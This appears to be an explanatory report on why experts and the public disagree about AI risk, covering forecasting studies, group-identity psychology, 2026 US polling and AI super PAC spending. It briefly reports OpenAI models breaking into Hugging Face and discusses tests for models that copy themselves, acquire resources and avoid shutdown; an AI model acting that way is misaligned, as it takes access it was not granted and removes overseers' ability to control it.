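The first attempt to answer this question was a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters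 had never properly understood the case for worrying.

The second attempt, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together on terms both sides accept in advance. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were safety researchers and generalists with a knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

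Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which are beliefs that, if changed, would change a person's position on the question in dispute. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

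| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one of those outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
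| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in the main forecast had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, almost as many lowered their estimates as raised them.

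Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and opponents' summaries closely matched believers' own. Concerned participants could explain that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing every human is hard. Sceptics could explain that progress had been faster than expected and that competition might make companies careless. The two groups had clearly heard one another, although some participants still felt misunderstood, and being able to list an argument is a modest standard of understanding.

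### What the cruxes explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement on average.

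The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. For example, Blake, a pseudonymous sceptic, began at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, began at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap. If METR did not find them, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome more likely, so on average they expected to end up about one percentage point closer.

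Other cruxes explained less. Progress in robotics would remove about 3% of a typical pair's disagreement, a war between major powers 2%, and a sudden hundredfold gain in the efficiency of AI systems a little over 1%. Several popular topics of public debate explained nothing. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4%, if the government required tests before release, or if Democrats and Republicans came to disagree sharply about how important AI is.

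Both groups cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all, though sceptics would give much more weight to superforecasters becoming worried. A change of mind among the alignment researchers would therefore bring the groups closer together, but both groups thought it unlikely. If it did not happen, the median concerned participant's estimate would rise to about 32%, so on average, finding out whether it happened would leave the groups further apart.

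This looks like judging evidence by who supplies it. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a more charitable explanation, that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But their data cannot rule out identity-protective reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to keep their standing in a group.

### Why they hardly converged

The groups disagreed more about when things would happen than about whether AI was dangerous. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to fall before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over a thousand years. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that new technology takes a long time to spread and that society would respond to early signs of danger. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans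 were to many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

One such demonstration may have come in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any argument they heard in 2023, but it doesn't settle the METR question, which also requires a finding that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

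Some of the shorter-term forecasts can also now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups underestimated the speed of progress, superforecasters by more. But success in a mathematics competition is little evidence about whether AI would ever kill anyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve by 2030 should help to show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views of long-term risks.

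The 2023 project shows that some disagreement about AI persists even when people understand each other's views. It cannot show how much of the wider quarrel is like this, because the organisers chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to collaborate well, and none of them was defending a bill or a business there. People also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars' own adversarial collaborations, only about 34% of respondents clearly reported that beliefs had shifted.

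Outside such projects, people often know less about their opponents' case. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less worried because they do not know the ideas, or they may not have read about them because the danger seemed far-fetched. The institute's sceptics had read the arguments and were still sceptical, so teaching the others might change fewer minds than safety advocates hope.

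The kind of claim people disagree about also matters. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. By that scheme, the institute's participants disagreed mainly about causes, such as whether advanced AI would develop goals that led it to kill people and whether humans could stop it. Values had little to do with their dispute, though they account for much of the divide between ethics researchers and safety researchers. Experience could in principle settle the participants' dispute, though perhaps too late to help.

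### Disagreement inside the camps

The concerned participants disagreed with one another, which suggests that group membership did not dictate their opinions. Their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 2.4% to 55%. They also disagreed about what future events would mean. Six thought that explosive economic growth, with world output rising by more than 15% in a single year, would be reassuring because it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI. The other five thought it would be a bad sign. Some thought it would be good news if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because it would mean that the tests were working.

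Safety advocates were still having a similar dispute over strategy in autumn 2026. Some want to stop the development of the most advanced AI, while others would rather back the most responsible developers. Their choice depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction. If he is right, it hardly matters how careful the builder is, and helping Anthropic is a mistake. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects other companies to carry on regardless has a reason to want a careful company in the lead. People who share a fear, a social circle and even a funder can therefore disagree on the most important decision their movement faces.

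These splits are evidence against the idea that people take all their opinions from their camp. Tribalism could still exist on a smaller scale, since a faction can treat people with very similar views as traitors.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what to do. One of the institute's sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend building on agreement of this sort. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties support the same policy but disagree about the reasons for it. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments could adopt without settling where rights come from.

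Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They suggest several areas of AI policy where one might work. People who fear for democracy today and people who fear for humanity's long-term future both have reason to oppose disinformation produced with AI. Both groups might want limits on military AI, and campaigners with near-term and long-term concerns have already worked together on that. Both might also support more caution in publishing research that could be misused, some because criminals might exploit it now and others because of what more advanced systems could do later.

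The last example shows that common ground depends on which groups are involved. Caution about publication might unite ethics and safety researchers, but many defenders of open models object to it. Safety advocates and the open-source camp look more likely to agree on rules for companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Both could support such rules while still disagreeing about how much a chatbot helps a would-be attacker.

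Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can go wrong. Because the parties have never examined their differences, they may not know when the agreement will stop holding. A quick deal can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI development", which hides the conflict without producing a rule. The Carnegie statement of 2024 ran some of this risk, since it left open which models to hold back.

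People's different reasons for supporting a policy also tend to matter again when someone has to write down the details. An ethics researcher and a safety advocate might both support compulsory testing of AI systems. The first may want tests for discrimination in software that screens job applicants, much of which is far less advanced than frontier models. The second may want tests for dangerous abilities in a handful of the largest models. When a bill has to specify which systems it covers and what they must be tested for, the two may find that they never supported the same policy.

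## How does group identity change what people believe about AI policy?

Differences over facts and values explain much of the disagreement about AI, but belonging to a camp can also change people's opinions directly. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen. Most of their experiments concern subjects other than AI, chiefly American party politics, and most participants were students or members of the public rather than policy professionals.

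### Favouring an arbitrary group

In 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his collaborators recruited 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol to test how little it takes to make people discriminate (Age of the Sage, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*). The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each boy his group, supposedly based on his answers but actually chosen at random. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their group.

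Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the boys in their study favoured their own group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that the boys did so even when it reduced the total that both groups received, and they judge that the finding has held up relatively well.

In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) tested whether 1,850 people favoured their own group. They sorted participants into groups by a colour-identification task and had them compete against a member of the other group for a bonus. Participants then chose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving up a little so that someone else would get more. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient belonged to the participant's own group, and the bias appeared in every country. The more generous participants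 discriminated more, so concern for others does not protect against the bias.

These experiments show that favouritism can begin without any conflict of interest, but they measured gifts of money, not beliefs, and AI camps are far from arbitrary. A meta-analysis that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise found that the bias grows when people feel they chose their group, or when researchers prompt them to see the other group as immoral. People generally choose their AI camp, and some already regard their opponents as immoral.

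### Judging a policy by its party

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) tested whether a party's endorsement could outweigh a policy's content. Cohen recruited 79 students, all strongly liberal or strongly conservative, and gave each a fake newspaper report about a welfare proposal he had invented. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month and ended after eighteen months. In half the reports, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the policy, and in the other half the percentages were reversed. The students then rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

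| Mean support | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous policy, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh policy, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous policy, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh policy, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In one study by Cohen, liberals supported even a harsh welfare programme if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even a lavish one if Republicans did. In a second study, liberals who saw no party names rated the generous policy 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When Cohen attributed the generous policy to Republicans and the harsh one to Democrats, liberals rated the harsh one 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

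Inattention does not explain this. In a third study, conservatives who saw party names and those who saw none gave similar ratings of how closely they had read the report, and they remembered as many details. A fourth study suggested that the party's position changed what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought were at stake. Yet students in the first study rated party views as the smallest influence on their opinion, at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the proposal.

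Cohen's samples were small, and he chose students with strong political views, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people. But Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found a similar effect outside the laboratory. Their paper, *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two reforms in Finland and found that voters moved towards welfare changes that their own parties had introduced.

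Better information seems to weaken the effect. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen likewise expected group influence to be strongest where a policy's merits are ambiguous. Many AI bills are ambiguous, since few readers can say what a testing requirement would cost or prevent.

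### Reading evidence to suit the group

People can also use their skill at examining evidence to serve their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that identity-protective reasoning, or weighing evidence to keep one's standing in a group, can make sense for an individual. One voter's mistaken belief about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a voter whose belief offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, and perhaps work.

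Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients without the cream got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the patients with the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those without it, which suggests that the cream did harm. The cream can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so for some participants the data favoured the cream or the ban.

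59% of participants answered wrongly. On the skin cream question, people with better numeracy, meaning skill with quantitative information, did better regardless of their politics. On the gun ban question, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's political side. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept the easy answer when they like it and do the harder calculation when they don't.

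The claim that numeracy makes the bias worse is the weakest part of the study. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been quite small. Later studies cast more doubt on the claim. Emil Persson and colleagues reran the experiment in 2021 under a preregistered plan and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. People, including numerate ones, may still read data to suit their side, but these results undermine the claim that numerate people do it more.

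Group loyalty can bias how carefully a critic checks different papers, even when all of the critic's objections are valid. The blogger 1a3orn found real weaknesses in the citations behind one paper's case for restricting open models. Those weaknesses exist whether or not group loyalty guided the effort. To tell if it did, we would need to know whether 1a3orn would have checked a paper defending open models just as carefully.

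### The cost of dissent

Kahan's theory assumes that groups punish members who disagree, which the gun-ban experiment did not test. The best-known evidence on group pressure comes from Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. Asch had each student answer after several of his assistants, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. Students went along with the assistants on about 37% of those rounds, and about three-quarters did so at least once. Students conformed far less often if one assistant answered correctly. Some who conformed told Asch afterwards that they had doubted their own judgement, while others said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

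In 1951, Stanley Schachter studied how groups treat a member who disagrees. He placed assistants in student clubs that were discussing how to treat a juvenile delinquent. One assistant disagreed with the majority throughout. Members spent much of the discussion trying to persuade him, and afterwards they tended to rank him as the person they would most like to exclude. They did not reject an assistant who disagreed at first but later adopted the majority's view.

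If AI camps behave similarly, they will look more united than they are, because some members will keep their doubts to themselves. The evidence for this is thin. Bristow and colleagues chose not to name their helpers, which suggests they thought association with the subject could be harmful, but that is an anecdote about one essay. Asch's students were judging the length of lines among strangers. Dissent may be riskier in an AI camp, which can include a person's employer, funders and friends.

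### Trusting different sources

People who trust different sources can read the same evidence and move further apart, even if none of them is biased. Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that releasing a model's weights would make a serious biological attack more likely. Both then read a report that concludes it would.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest to use with odds. A reader multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if its claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose two readers both start with odds of 1 to 1. The first trusts the authors and thinks the report is four times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The second considers the authors alarmist and thinks the report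 is half as likely if the claim is true, so his odds become 1 to 2, or about 33%.

The readers began in agreement and are now 47 percentage points apart, though both applied the rule correctly. If a second, independent report appears and each reader judges it as they judged the first, her estimate will rise to 94% and his will fall to 20%.

If the second reader merely thought that the researchers would warn of danger whatever the facts, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50%. For the warning to make him less worried, he must think that a real danger would have led to a different report, perhaps one with experimental data. A reader who expected well-funded researchers to find strong evidence if it existed might reasonably become less worried on seeing weak citations.

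One of Cohen's results fits this objection. Each party's endorsement influenced students more when it went against the party's reputation. With Republican backing, students rated the generous policy at 4.94 and the harsh one at 3.70. With Democratic backing, they rated the harsh policy at 4.59 and the generous one at 3.88, though this second difference was only marginally significant. People have good reason to believe a source that speaks against its usual bias. But trust alone explains less well why the students denied that their party had influenced them, since people have no reason to hide that they rely on a trusted source. The students may not have noticed that they were relying on their party.

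The objection also doesn't explain where trust comes from. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while Democrats trusted the European Union more than Republicans did. A reader who trusts a source because of its record is reasoning well. If he trusts it because it belongs to his side, he may still reason correctly from that trust, but the trust itself comes from group loyalty.

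An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same report on open-model risk while independently varying its authors' camp and the accuracy of their past forecasts. Researchers would also pay readers for accurate answers, to discourage them from answering out of loyalty to their side. If readers care only about reliability, they should respond equally to authors with equal records, whichever camp the authors come from. If their views still shift more towards those of authors from their own camp, trust in a known record cannot explain the difference. A sceptic could reply that a good record on other questions is weak evidence of reliability on biology.

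A stricter version of this test would use groups as arbitrary as Tajfel's, such as people who like Klee's paintings. Liking Klee is unrelated to knowing about pathogens, so if people believed a report on pathogens more because the people who wrote it also liked Klee, that would be hard to defend as reasonable trust. If no such effect appeared, it might still exist in real camps, because people care more about them.

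Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated partisan messages about immigration from the political leaders who delivered them. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, similarly varied both the content and the source of media messages about AI. Changing the messenger can show that the source matters, but to learn why, researchers also have to control how reliable people think the source is.

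### Experiments on AI policy

Most experiments on AI policy have studied framing, or changing what people think by emphasising one aspect of a subject over another. For the largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The statements were fictitious so that respondents would not attribute them to a real leader.

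Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

The statements also brought people's views closer together. People who already viewed the technologies favorably responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who viewed them unfavorably responded more to the optimistic one. If people had been protecting an identity, they should have resisted the statement that contradicted their view. Battiston and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that the public's views on AI were not yet tribal in late 2024. However, the study didn't attribute the statements to any party or camp, so the results don't show how people would have responded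 if it had.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, delivered by either a scientist or a journalist. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The choice of messenger made little difference, but scientists and journalists are not rival camps in AI policy, so this is only weak evidence that group labels do not matter.

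*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the question by varying whether a proposed AI rule was developed by the government or by private firms. It also varies whether the rule puts safety or innovation first and whether it is national or international. The researchers predicted that government proposals would be more popular, especially on the left. That result would not necessarily show tribalism, since someone can reasonably suspect a company of writing rules to suit itself. Many Americans do seem wary of this. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a 2026 survey of more than 1,600 people, found that respondents trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety.

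None of these experiments appears to attribute the same rule to rival AI camps. A direct test would tell some people that Anthropic wrote a testing requirement and tell others that Andreessen's firm wrote it. The test would probably work poorly on the general public, because many people would not know what either name stood for.

Party cues may be easier to study as the parties take clearer positions. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no significant partisan difference through 2025 in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but found a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, addresses identity more directly. The trial, scheduled for August to November 2026, would have some participants reflect on their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organisations that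 deal with different consequences of AI. The registration gives no results.

### Do the results apply to people who make policy?

None of these AI experiments tested policy professionals such as congressional staff, lobbyists or think tank researchers. In the closest study, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties in the early period, even for some types of regulation that might have been expected to be controversial. They attribute this partly to AI being a new issue on which legislators had no established party positions to follow. We can infer little from this about the lobbyists and advocates in AI camps, who have had positions to follow for years.

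Professionals may be less open to group influence than the public. They can read a bill and often understand what it would do, and in the study NOMIS described, clear policy information reduced people's reliance on party cues. An aide who misjudges a bill may also help pass a bad law and damage her own reputation, whereas the voter in Kahan's account loses nothing by being wrong about the climate.

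Group identity may also influence professionals more than survey respondents. A professional's job may depend on staying in good standing with a camp, while a survey respondent risks nothing by changing sides. Knowing more did not make Cohen's students less susceptible to group influence, although they were hardly experts. Professionals also know who wrote each proposal and what the author has wanted before, which gives them better reasons for distrust but also more opportunity for prejudice.

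The experiments on the public show that group influence is possible among professionals, but they don't measure how strong it is or whether it is stronger or weaker than among voters. Researchers could find out by sending staff and advocates the same draft clause under different authors' names. The clause would have to be unfamiliar, because many people in this small field would recognise a real one and know who wrote it.

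## Has AI policy become a contest between parties and funders?

Voters can take cues on AI from their parties only if the parties differ, and party leaders began to differ during 2026. President Trump opposed stricter federal rules and, according to Leubsdorf's *Trump's adamant AI stance* (2026), called criticism of the technology another "hoax". In November, Democrats won control of Congress. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the long-Republican governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). However, voters have divided by party much less than their leaders have.

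### What voters of each party want

The size of the gap between the parties depends on what pollsters ask. The most useful series is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre asked largely the same people the same questions twice that year. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether people would support or oppose new data centres "in your area". *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports whether AI's growing use made people more concerned than excited. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on the pace of development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers whether people want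 more or less regulation. *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether they put safety or innovation first.

| Answer | Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
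| Oppose local data centres | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March 2026 | 57% | 39% |
| Oppose local data centres | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI* | Sept 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | Sept 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | 74% | 61% |

Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, though Democrats were keener. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22 in the Annenberg series, a change within sampling error. Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. As recently as December 2025, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* had found that Republicans leaned towards a local data centre by 15 points and Democrats leaned against one by 5. If voters had simply been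 choosing sides, Republicans should have warmed to data centres as Democrats turned against them.

Democrats used to be less worried about AI than Republicans. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, and in 2023, 46% were, compared with 59% of Republicans. By 2025, the two parties were equally concerned.

Trust has changed more than policy preferences. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, and people may reasonably doubt a government run by their opponents. But the parties also diverged on AI companies, which 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans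 distrusted in 2024, compared with 65% and 53% in 2026. Democrats may have been reacting to technology executives' support for Trump, or to the companies' conduct.

Republicans have not adopted Trump's view of AI. In the September survey of likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. Most Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought that he did.

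Small changes in wording can create or remove a partisan gap. In one AI Policy Institute survey, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. In another, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted the government to create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models. The policies are similar, but the second question put the government in charge, which may have deterred some Republicans.

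The parties differ more over how to deal with other countries. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Republicans also care more about competing with China. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when warned that America might lose its lead.

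Neither party had a clear lead on AI before the election. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI.

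### Alliances across the parties

In 2025, Hawley and Bannon joined Bernie Sanders in opposing the tech right's attempt to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists union leaders, seventeen Republican governors and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, among the other opponents. The Senate removed the provision almost unanimously. Greene had voted for the bill containing it and later said she had not known it was there. When she found out, she opposed it as a violation of states' rights, although her party's leaders and president still wanted the bill. She judged the clause by its content, or at least by a principle she put ahead of her party's endorsement.

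The populists have their own reasons for restraining AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Some evangelicals object to building anything that might supersede human beings, whom they believe God made in his image. But part of the hostility is older than the dispute over AI, which gave some populists another reason to oppose people they already disliked. Populists were already fighting Silicon Valley over visas for skilled foreign workers, and they attacked the appointment of the investor Sriram Krishnan as a White House AI adviser before Trump had taken office.

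Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof". In Allen's view, Trump signalled that the technology companies were on the right side, while Republicans such as Greene and Senator Marsha Blackburn signalled the opposite. Republican voters therefore had no single cue to follow, which may help explain why so many were unsure about Trump's AI policy.

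Elections can also lead politicians to adopt the other side's policies. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a strong Trump supporter, reversed his position during a tight race and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres, but a Democrat won the office.

Democrats agree more on the need for AI rules than on what those rules should be. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) compares several of their candidates. Abdul El-Sayed, running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener in California was known for a law about transparency at AI companies, and Matt Little in Minnesota wanted a national ban on building data centres. Other Democrats accepted help from the tech right. Neither the tech right's super PACs nor those of the safety advocates simply followed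 party lines. In Florida's 25th district, the tech right's super PACs backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety advocates' super PACs backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

### Who paid, and how much

The tech right's network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman together. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs, and Anthropic itself gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Such a gift may still help a campaign indirectly by paying for other work that donors would otherwise have had to fund.

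Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both networks copied a method cryptocurrency companies used in 2024, collecting a very large fund to reward sympathetic candidates of either party and punish hostile ones.

Their largest fight was within one party, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, by Sledge's count. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan's total, over $23 million, may be higher because his source counted an allied group or a later filing.

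Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters opposed regulation. Leading the Future defeated Bores but didn't get a nominee who shared its views. It may still have achieved something if it wanted other legislators to notice his defeat.

Published totals for the whole election range from about $50 million to $250 million because they cover different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which includes cryptocurrency money.

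| What the total covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The two networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| The two networks, in nearly 50 races, shortly before election day | More than $50 million | Curi |
| All AI-focused super PACs, including the left populists', filings to 6 November | $72.3 million | Gage |
| AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million | Stan |
| AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | $250 million | White |

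White attributes $170 million of the combined sum to cryptocurrency groups. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches Stan's figure because Stan took it from White's tracker. Gage used a different tracker, and the two may differ in which committees they count as AI groups. Donors' pledges were larger. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen's firm, Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs. Leading the Future reportedly had about $100 million of its own at launch and just over $20 million at the end, but that does not mean it spent $80 million on campaign advertising. Gage puts the tech right's spending for and against candidates at only $27.9 million.

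The industry's opponents were well funded. Safety advocates and left populists together spent $44.4 million, and some of their money came from the industry's own employees.

### What the November results can show

Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent a reported $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the network's other general-election money went to candidates in safe seats.

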